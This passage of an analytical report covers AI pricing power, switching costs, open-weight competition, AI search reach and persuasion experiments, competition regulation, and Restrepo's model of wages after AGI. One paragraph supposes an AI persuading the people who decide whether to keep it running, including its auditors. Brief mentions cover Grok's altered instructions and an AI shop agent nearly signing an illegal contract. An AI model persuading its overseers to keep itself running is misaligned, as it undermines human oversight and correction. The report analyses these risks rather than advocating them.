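The cost of switching also explains why customers might wait out a short interruption. Over 18 days, the rival's model would be worth about $18 more to this programmer than it cost to use. Spending $60 to switch would make sense only if the suspension seemed likely to last much longer.

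Developers sometimes force customers to switch models anyway. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 mini, a cheap model for bulk work, to shut down on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that customers who move to the recommended replacement will pay four times the old price for input and 2.5 times the old price for output. A business that puts in 100 million tokens (fragments of words) a month and gets 10 million back would see its bill rise from $45 to $150. OpenAI also sells a smaller model that would cost $15 for the same amount of text, if it is good enough for the job. Customers who paid to adapt GPT-5 mini to their own data lose that work when it shuts down.

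### How open-weight models lower the limit

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so companies that host one compete on price and tend to charge little more than the computing costs them. Edwards and Emberson estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so an open model is usually a little worse than a closed one and much cheaper. The figures below are hypothetical and continue the same example.

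| Customer's only alternative | Its price | Leader's extra value | Switching cost | Most the leader can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $65 |
| Closed rival | $20 | $15 | $5 | $40 |
| Open-weight model, close behind | $8 | $20 | $5 | $33 |
| Open-weight model, far behind | $8 | $45 | $5 | $58 |

When a customer has several alternatives, the one that sets the lowest limit on price determines how much a supplier can charge. An open model that was far behind would make no difference while the customer could still turn to a closed rival, but it would matter a good deal if the closed companies merged or agreed to raise prices together.

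If progress became much faster, an open model four months behind might not be a useful alternative for difficult research. It could still be good enough for sorting invoices, where a cleverer model would add little.

A company that runs an open model on its own server also does not have to worry about a cut-off or, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) observes, a retirement date. Cursor had moved in this direction by building its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But after an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, Cursor said it would look into phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees found no American open model that could match the Chinese ones on price and performance. If governments bar the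 use of the best open models, American developers can charge their customers more.

### Countries with neither chips nor models

Most countries will buy AI from foreign companies. In a hypothetical country where 10 million workers use the leading model and each values it at $65 a month, the total value is $7.8 billion a year. At a price of $40 a month, the country pays foreign companies $4.8 billion a year and gains $3 billion. A good open-weight model would lower the price to $33 and raise the gain to about $3.8 billion. If there were no alternative, the supplier could charge the full $7.8 billion, leaving the country no better off than before it had AI.

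Competition between suppliers keeps prices down, but it offers little protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. Five companies subject to American law own most of the world's AI compute. The US Commerce Department has announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, so renting computers abroad doesn't guarantee supply. A country can download an open-weight model and keep it permanently, but it needs its own chips to run the model in an emergency. A modest stock of chips, enough for hospitals, tax offices and power stations, would make the country harder to threaten.

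Some countries could offer land and electricity for data centres. The host government can tax a data centre or disconnect it, a power that Epoch AI's figures don't reflect because they record who owns the chips, not where they are. Using that power would deter future investors, though, and the chips would be out of date in a few years.

Many poor countries earn foreign currency by exporting goods and services that depend on cheap labour, which is how other countries caught up with richer ones in the past. If AI takes over that work, poor countries could lose the income they need to rent AI, even at a price close to the cost of running the machines.

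## AI answers and AI persuasion

The companies that rent out AI models also answer a growing share of the world's questions. An AI could dominate what people know and believe only if it reached most of them, they accepted its answers without checking, and those answers changed their minds. Researchers have measured reach, reliance and persuasion separately, mostly in different countries and with different systems.

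### How many people AI reaches

Google puts short AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. According to Thubron, in *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search*, Google claims more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, which answers in the style of a chatbot. The AI Overviews figure may include people who scroll past the summaries without reading them.

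Far fewer people turn to AI for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent called it their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use was 17 per cent among the youngest adults and 5 per cent among the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette noted that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

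Far more people get news from other sources than from chatbots. In the same survey, 54 per cent of people got news from social media and video networks, 52 per cent from television and 51 per cent from news websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Including chatbots with social media and video raises the 54 per cent to only 56, so most people who get news from a chatbot also get it from social media or video.

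A few companies supply most of the AI answers. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, estimates that Google handles more than 90 per cent of British searches, according to The Tech Portal's *UK orders Google to change AI search rules* (2026). In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested four leading assistants: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so at least three of the four depended on OpenAI or Google.

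### How often people check the answers

In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults with their consent. Its report *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result after 15 per cent of the searches without a summary and 8 per cent of those with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary after only 1 per cent of the searches that produced one. They stopped browsing altogether on 26 per cent of the pages with a summary and 16 per cent of those without.

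The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them more often for long searches and questions, and someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not want to read further. If the summaries did cause the whole difference, websites got 9 clicks instead of 15 from every 100 searches with a summary, a loss of 40 per cent. But fewer than one search in five had a summary, so websites would have lost only about 7 per cent of all their clicks from Google.

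The Financial Times reported a much bigger loss, with search traffic down 25 to 30 per cent, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). By Pew's figures, AI summaries could explain a fall of that size only if they appeared on about two-thirds of the searches that used to bring readers to the paper. Otherwise, something else was also reducing its search traffic.

The EBU and BBC mainly wanted to know whether the answers were right. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free version of each assistant, in 14 languages, and graded 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. The most common fault, in 31 per cent of answers, was poor sourcing, such as giving no source or citing one that did not support the claim. A fifth of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did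 worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30 to 37 per cent.

Some of the mistakes were basic. The EBU and BBC's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, although the page it cited had the right answer. Copilot left Sweden out of NATO's membership because it relied on an article from 2023.

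Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they had some interest in finding fault. The test also used models from mid-2025, and error rates are probably lower today because assistants were already improving. When the BBC repeated its own earlier test, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

Random mistakes don't give anyone power, because they don't push people in a chosen direction. But if few people check an answer against its source, few would notice a deliberate slant either. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

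People who use chatbots for news claim to be more careful. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and nearly half of those users (4 per cent of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original story. They may be overstating it, since the Reuters Institute asked people to remember what they did, while Pew recorded it. Worldwide, 44 per cent of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 20 per cent of the general public. Tegmark's Omega Team spent about two years building trust in its news channels before it used them to persuade anyone.

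### How much AI changes minds

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, the AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points.

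The researchers tested 19 models and eight strategies. Models were most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

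They also took a small open-weight model, had it draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and used a second AI to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A company without the most chips or the best model can therefore still have a very persuasive AI.

A newer set of experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The AI's human opponents included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, could spend hours researching them on full pay, and competed for prizes of up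 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Coached debaters were slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

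The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

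In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o was less accurate when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to focus on information. Only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. However, the inaccurate claims do not seem to be why the models persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive.

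Readers couldn't tell how accurate their partner was. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much of what people read was false and how strongly they felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A developer might be able to make a persuasive AI more accurate without making it less persuasive, but couldn't count on users to notice the improvement.

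Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers went back to people from the newer experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the political positions again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect in the donation experiment was undetectable after four and a half months.

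### Why the measurements do not add up to control

Suppose the 10 per cent of the public who get news from a chatbot each week all had one of these conversations, and every chatbot argued for the same side. Average public opinion would shift by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale at first, and 0.2 points of that shift would remain several months later. If the entire public had the conversation, the lasting shift would be about 1.9 points. That might decide a close referendum, but it is far from control of public opinion.

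Even this is probably too high, because most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine unless somebody pays them. People who already get news from chatbots also tend to be unusually interested in news, and people at either political extreme are more likely than average to use chatbots this way. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller with people who already knew more about the issue.

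If two opposing campaigns use equally good AIs, much of the effect may cancel out. A campaign using elite human debaters against an AI would be about 5 points behind per conversation, if opposing effects simply subtract. Cheap open-weight models make such a mismatch less likely. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access does not protect people from the supplier. If both campaigns rent a model from the same company, that company can decide which positions the model will argue for and how well.

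That persuasive effects fade is less reassuring if people talk to the same AI regularly. Suppose 40 per cent of any change in opinion survives each month, and a person has one conversation a month that moves them 12.9 points. The changes would build up towards 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. The experiments did not test that, and it seems unlikely, since a person who already agrees has less room to move.

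An AI acting for itself might need to persuade only the few people who decide whether to keep it running, including the auditors who check its work. They would read far more of its writing than a survey participant does, and they couldn't ignore it without neglecting their jobs.

### Answers that never argue

An answer can shape opinion without arguing for a position. Someone who asks when a new tax starts has little reason to be on guard against persuasion. But whoever controls the answer decides whether to mention who pays the tax, whose estimate of its cost to use, and whether to call it a levy or a reform.

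In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message by an AI instead of talking to it. Conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, a difference of about 3 to 3.6 points, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. An ordinary Google summary would presumably do much less, because these messages were meant to persuade and the typical summary in Pew's data was only 67 words long. But people see summaries far more often than they have political conversations with a chatbot.

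Having many sources also protects people less if they ask an AI which ones to believe. A third of those who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbots to assess how reliable a source is. This use ranks high in places with little press freedom or little trust in the news, such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary. An AI used this way can weaken a rival newspaper by rating it unreliable, without contradicting any of its stories.

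Clumsy attempts at steering are easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the subject was out of place. It would have been much harder for them to notice if Grok's summaries of a trade dispute had always left out the same country's complaint.

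Such an omission also isn't false information in the usual sense, since every sentence in the summary may be true. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. False information and the centralization of power both ranked among the five most severe. A selective answer could contribute to the centralization of power even if everything in it is true.

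This could happen without anyone intending it. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people can lose the ability to tell truth from fiction, or come to depend on AI for their thinking, without any single system behaving badly. Writers on gradual disempowerment make a similar argument about culture. Companies would only have to make AI answers convenient enough that people stopped looking elsewhere. No experiment has followed people long enough to show how much years of such answers would change their beliefs.

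### What competition authorities have done

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules specifically for the company. In June 2026 it used this power to require Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews and other AI search features (Mann, 2026, *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*). Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them keep their work out of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model. Google has nine months to comply.

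Previously, a publisher that blocked Google's AI risked becoming harder to find in ordinary search results too. Google says opting out will not affect a site's ranking, and it plans to offer the new controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*).

The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate payment, but a single publisher will have little leverage. If one newspaper withdraws its report on a flood, Google can summarize another's. News sites made up only 5 per cent of the sources cited in the AI summaries that Pew Research Center examined, while Wikipedia, Reddit and Google's YouTube together made up 15 per cent. Publishers would have more power if they withdrew together, but Google's summaries would then rely on the remaining sources, and might get worse, until Google paid the publishers to return. Clear links will help publishers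 only if readers start to click on them.

In September 2026 the regulator also proposed a rule on user choice in search. It published the responses on 26 October and was still analysing them (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). Making it easier to switch would limit one company's influence over opinion more than paying publishers would, unless the alternatives all depended on the same model.

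In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them opt out while staying in search results.

Competition rules of this kind deal with payment, credit and choice. A summary that credited all its sources but always left out the same side of an argument would comply with the British opt-out and attribution rules. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing such bias, because it requires the largest search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate. Each company assesses its own risks, and outside auditors then check whether it has met its obligations.

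## Restrepo's model of an economy that no longer needs human work

Regulators can make Google credit publishers, but most people live on wages. What they gain from AI therefore depends largely on whether employers still need them. History gives some grounds for optimism. For more than two centuries, new machines have destroyed particular jobs while wages in general have risen, because people still had to run the machines and became more productive by using them.

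### Engels' pause and Leontief's horses

Wages can take a long time to rise. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output and pay in Britain during and after the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46 per cent but real wages grew by only 12 per cent, with no wage growth at all between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

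Owners of capital took most of the early gains. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late 18th century to about half in the middle of the 19th, while the share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to more than 40. Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce and very profitable, and that its owners reinvested their profits. By about 1850 the country had enough capital to make full use of the technology, and wages began to keep up with output. Labour's share had returned to its old level by 1900. The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the whole pattern because he estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing.

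British workers eventually gained because more looms and locomotives required more people to operate them. The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that this would last. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that output per worker, the usual measure of productivity, can rise either because machines help workers or because machines replace them. When farmers replaced horses with tractors, the harvest per remaining horse went up even as horses became less useful.

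In another passage, reproduced on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief predicted that people would lose their importance in production much as horses had. His reason, given in 1982 and quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), was that earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over the work of the nervous system. People who lost jobs to earlier machines could move to work that required thinking, but it is less clear what work they could move to after losing jobs to computers.

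Leontief also wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote, and he wanted voters to choose shorter working hours and income support. Unlike horses, people can also own the tractors that replace them. His worry about unemployment was premature at best, since American employers have added more than 60 million jobs since 1979, many of them involving work that computers couldn't do. But farmers gave up their horses once the animals' work was worth less than their feed, and a person with no property, no effective vote and no work that a machine can't do more cheaply would be in much the same position.

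### Work that people or compute can do

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if such jobs ran out. The paper is a chapter for a book on transformative AI and is still a preliminary draft. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses.

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks. The amount of any task that gets done is *L* + *Q*/*α*, where *L* and *Q* are the human work and compute put into it, and *α* is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If matching an hour of bookkeeping takes five units of compute, then 100 hours from bookkeepers and 1,000 units of compute produce 300 hours' worth of bookkeeping.

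Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. In the model, the arrival of AGI means that *α* becomes finite for every task. A computer can then do anything a person does, though it may need an enormous amount of compute. For physical work, he counts the energy and machinery that the computer uses as part of the compute.

He then divides tasks into bottleneck and supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the economy gets ever more of that work or an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. His examples include food and energy production, scientific research, decision-making and national security. A task is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of that work and without its price exploding. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics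 as examples.

In the long run, compute does all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people ran the power grid while compute expanded everything else. Either growth would stall for lack of electricity, or the value of an extra hour's work on the grid would keep rising. Eventually that value would exceed the cost of using compute for the work, however high, and power companies would start to automate. But the price of supplementary work may never rise that far. A hotel receptionist might keep their job because the compute needed to replace them would be more valuable elsewhere.

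Restrepo says only that much of today's work *may* never be automated. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, turns this possibility into a prediction. In Restrepo's model, if every kind of work turns out to be a bottleneck, compute does some of each kind.

Once compute is doing some of every bottleneck task, an hour of human work has the same effect as a delivery of extra chips, because it frees compute for use elsewhere. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

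*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C* × *H*),

where *Q* is now the economy's total compute, *H* is the number of workers, *C* is the compute needed to replace one of them and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Restrepo allows for many different skills, and he measures each worker by whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to replace. Supplementary work adds a further term to the sum, but that term has an upper limit.

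Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other, so more of one makes the other more valuable. After AGI, they add together, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, so output grows as fast as compute even if the workforce shrinks. Each worker earns *A* × *C*, the value of the compute their work saves. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise their employers would replace them.

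### How wages can rise, fall and still end up higher

A hypothetical economy with 100 workers and two tasks, making goods and delivering them, shows how this affects pay. Its daily output in euros is 100 × √(making × delivery), so output is zero unless both tasks are done. Machines need one unit of compute to match a worker at making goods and four to match one at deliveries.

| Stage | Compute | Daily output | Daily wage | Labour share |
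|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 0 | €5,000 | €50 | 100% |
| Machines can make goods | 10,000 | €100,000 | €500 | 50% |
| Machines can also deliver | 10,000 | €260,000 | €100 | 3.8% |
| Compute grows a hundredfold | 1,000,000 | €25,010,000 | €100 | 0.04% |

In the second row, all the workers have moved to deliveries, and their pay has risen tenfold because there are so many goods to deliver. In the third row, machines can deliver too, and the same compute produces more than twice as much. But a worker now saves only four units of compute, worth €25 each, so the wage falls to €100. After that, the wage stays at €100 however much the economy grows, so labour's share of output approaches zero.

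The final wage is still twice what workers earned before there were machines. Restrepo proves that total wages can never fall below their level in an economy without AI, provided that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. Suppose ten workers from the third row moved to a zone without AI. Together they would produce €500 a day, as in the first row, and the rest of the economy would lose the €1,000 they had been earning. Since a competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, no such move can increase output. Workers must therefore be earning at least as much as they would in the zone.

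This is less comforting than it sounds, because Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute. Real workers today are closer to the second row, since they already use computers and some earn a premium for work that computers can't do. In the example, the last step cuts pay by 80 per cent, and Restrepo's theorem still holds. In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly consider it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

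How suddenly this happens depends on what is limiting automation. If AI developers know how to automate a task but compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise along the way, although pay in the affected occupations falls for a while. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate the task, wages can drop overnight when somebody works it out. Lichtenberg compares the second case with the American building trades in 2026, where workers on data-centre projects earn an average of about $81,800 a year, 32 per cent more than on other sites. On Restrepo's account, such a premium would disappear once a machine could do the wiring.

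### Why comparative advantage does not protect the labour share

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. By the same reasoning, people might still have work even if AI were better at everything, because they could do the tasks where its lead is smallest.

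In slides for the paper, Restrepo imagines AI making bread and people making wine. Both sides gain at first. But compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the economy soon has far more bread and no more wine. It then makes sense to use some of the compute to make wine. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which doesn't require both sides to specialize. When one country is far larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their prices.

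Comparative advantage still determines what people do. In the example above, they all deliver goods, because that is where a person saves the most compute. It means people can find something worth doing, but it doesn't mean their pay will rise with output or cover the rent. Horses also had a comparative advantage over tractors at some task, but that didn't guarantee their work would cover their upkeep.

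### How small the labour share could become

Restrepo also derives an upper limit on labour's share of income. It is the compute needed to replace all the workers, divided by that amount plus all the machine compute:

labour share ≤ *C* × *H* / (*Q* + *C* × *H*).

As a rough value for *C*, he uses estimates of the human brain's computing power, which range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight billion people would then equal between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second. If machines could perform 10²⁸, the limit would be 0.08 per cent with the low brain estimate and 44 per cent with the high one. The machine totals below are illustrative, but Restrepo mentions a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴, at which labour's share would be practically zero.

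| Machine operations per second | Limit if a brain does 10¹⁵ | Limit if a brain does 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10²⁵ | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10³¹ | 0.00008% | 0.08% |

The world's AI chips are now near the top row. Epoch AI's figures imply the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of about 2 × 10²². But the formula describes an economy in which AGI already exists and compute does part of every bottleneck task, so the top row does not show labour's share today. If total compute kept tripling every year, as it roughly did in 2025, it would reach 10²⁸ in about 12 years. At the 20 to 30 per cent annual growth that Growiec and Prettner expect, it would take 50 to 72 years.

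The higher percentages probably overstate labour's share. They count all eight billion people, including children and pensioners, as if everyone worked around the clock like a chip. About 3.5 billion workers doing 40 hours a week provide as many hours as 830 million people working nonstop, which lowers the 44 per cent to about 8. A computer may also need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), language models need only 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations for reasoning tasks, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ a second for skilled physical work.

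Lichtenberg's article gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but Restrepo's estimate is for one brain. The article therefore understates the combined figure by a factor of eight billion, which makes human labour look even smaller.

### Physical work and checking the machines

The most direct way to avoid Restrepo's conclusion is to find a bottleneck that only people can handle, and Bara proposes physical work. Mathematics is easier to automate than folding laundry, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If some essential physical job can never be automated, and physical and cognitive work share income in fixed proportions, workers keep the physical share forever. In Bara's example that share is half, as in the second row of the table about deliveries.

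His argument holds only if the job can't be automated or compute stops growing. If automating the job merely takes a lot of compute, he agrees that labour's share eventually goes to zero. In his numerical example, there are half a million workers and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years. If compute tripled every year instead, those times would shrink to about two years and 17 years.

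Others think people will remain essential as inspectors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers Restrepo directly, arguing that AI agents whose work nobody checks will produce things that look valuable but aren't, and that these will erode the economy's capital. It argues that people "will indeed be missed" because somebody has to decide what is wanted, verify the results and take legal responsibility. Human checking can be useful today. At the shops Andon Labs set up, for example, an employee had to stop an AI from signing an illegal contract for onions. In the long run, though, people will keep this work only if AI can't learn to check reliably or if people refuse to trust it with the job. Legal responsibility may stay with people longer, since legislatures decide who can bear it, but signing for work they can't understand would give them little meaningful work.

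### Work that people want from people

Customers may also insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. People watch sport partly to see other people struggle as they do, and a faster robot wouldn't offer that. They add that richer people spend a larger share of their income on health care, entertainment and education. If that continued, demand could shift towards work where a human presence matters.

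Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. He concedes in his slides that this doesn't work for sport and art, but doubts that anything people value for cultural reasons can be a bottleneck. He says Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia, where there is little demand for quarterbacks. Even an art form that everyone treasured would make only a few performers rich.

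The disagreement is about how people would spend very high incomes. If they always spent a tenth of their money on services from other people, labour's share could never fall below about 10 per cent, and wages would rise with output however much compute there was. Such services would count as bottleneck work by Restrepo's definition, because their price would rise without limit, and his assumption that compute can do every task would be false for them. If people instead spent a fixed sum on live music and the rest of their growing income on things that machines make, musicians' share would fall towards zero.

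Thompson and colleagues also point out that growth could stop depending on labour even if machines could never replace athletes or therapists. Compute would only need to handle some set of tasks that can expand without limit while everything else stands still. People might therefore keep a great deal of work that they value doing for one another, even though the economy could grow without it.

### Land, energy and market power

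Restrepo's proof that workers can't lose fails if the economy depends on another scarce resource, such as land. A group that left to live without AI would need fields and fuel, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Suppose a worker earns €100 a day and spends €30 of it on food and housing. If solar farms and data centres pushed up the price of land until the same food and housing cost €110, the worker's wage would no longer cover them.

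Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, for instance through better farming or fusion power. Even if it didn't, Restrepo argues, wages and rents combined would still be higher than before, so people as a group would gain through the land they own. Tenants would gain little from this. How much people in general would benefit depends on who owns the land and the compute, which Restrepo leaves to policy.

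The model also assumes competitive markets, in which employers pay people what their work adds to output. A company that employed most of the workers in a region could pay them less, because they would have few other jobs to choose from. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but disastrous possibility in which ownership becomes very concentrated and a handful of AI companies control much of the world's cognitive work. It also warns that people who expect to lose to AI may stop learning skills. Each worker would then be easier to replace, which would lower *C* and, with it, the wage in Restrepo's formula.

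Thompson and colleagues also worry that if shareholders in AI companies became overwhelmingly rich, they might have enough political influence to change the rules so that workers no longer received what their work was worth. Restrepo predicts the wages that markets would pay under property and contract laws like today's, but nothing in the model ensures that those laws would last.

### How fast such an economy could grow

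The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have considered much faster growth. In their model, which Carvalho summarizes, AI that automates the production of ideas can make income per person infinite in a finite time. This is mathematically possible because growth makes further growth faster. If the first doubling of income takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years (10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20).

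In Restrepo's model, economic growth doesn't keep accelerating, even when AI does all the science. He assumes that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and he calls the strength of this effect *β*. Output then grows at *g* × (1 + 1/*β*), where *g* is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and *β* is 2, output grows at a very fast but constant rate of 30 per cent a year.

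The result depends heavily on treating the growth of compute as given, but a richer economy can buy more chips. If it spent a fixed share of its output on compute at constant prices, better technology would make compute grow faster, and the extra compute would make technology improve faster. The growth rate in Restrepo's equations would then rise without limit, as in the model by Aghion and his co-authors, until the economy ran short of something else.

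Thompson and colleagues think the more likely problem is that compute will grow too slowly. In data they reproduce, annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If chips stop getting better, doubling the world's compute means spending twice as much. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision can already do, which estimates that employing people will remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Compute might stop growing before it became cheap enough to replace most workers.

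Workers fare much better in some other models with fast growth than in Restrepo's. William Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital can easily replace labour but never perfectly. Capital ends up with nearly all the income there too, yet wages grow faster and faster because additional machines always make the remaining workers somewhat more productive. In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising because machines can replace workers completely. People could therefore be far better off with machines that are almost as good as they are in every respect than with machines that are exactly as good.

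### Jobs and productivity so far

One of the lowest forecasts for AI comes from Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate and a frequent co-author of Restrepo's. In 2024 he estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work Americans do, that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of that work, and that it would cut costs there by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives a rise in productivity of 0.66 per cent over the decade. His method can't account for new products or scientific discoveries, and he based the cost savings on experiments with the AI tools of the time.

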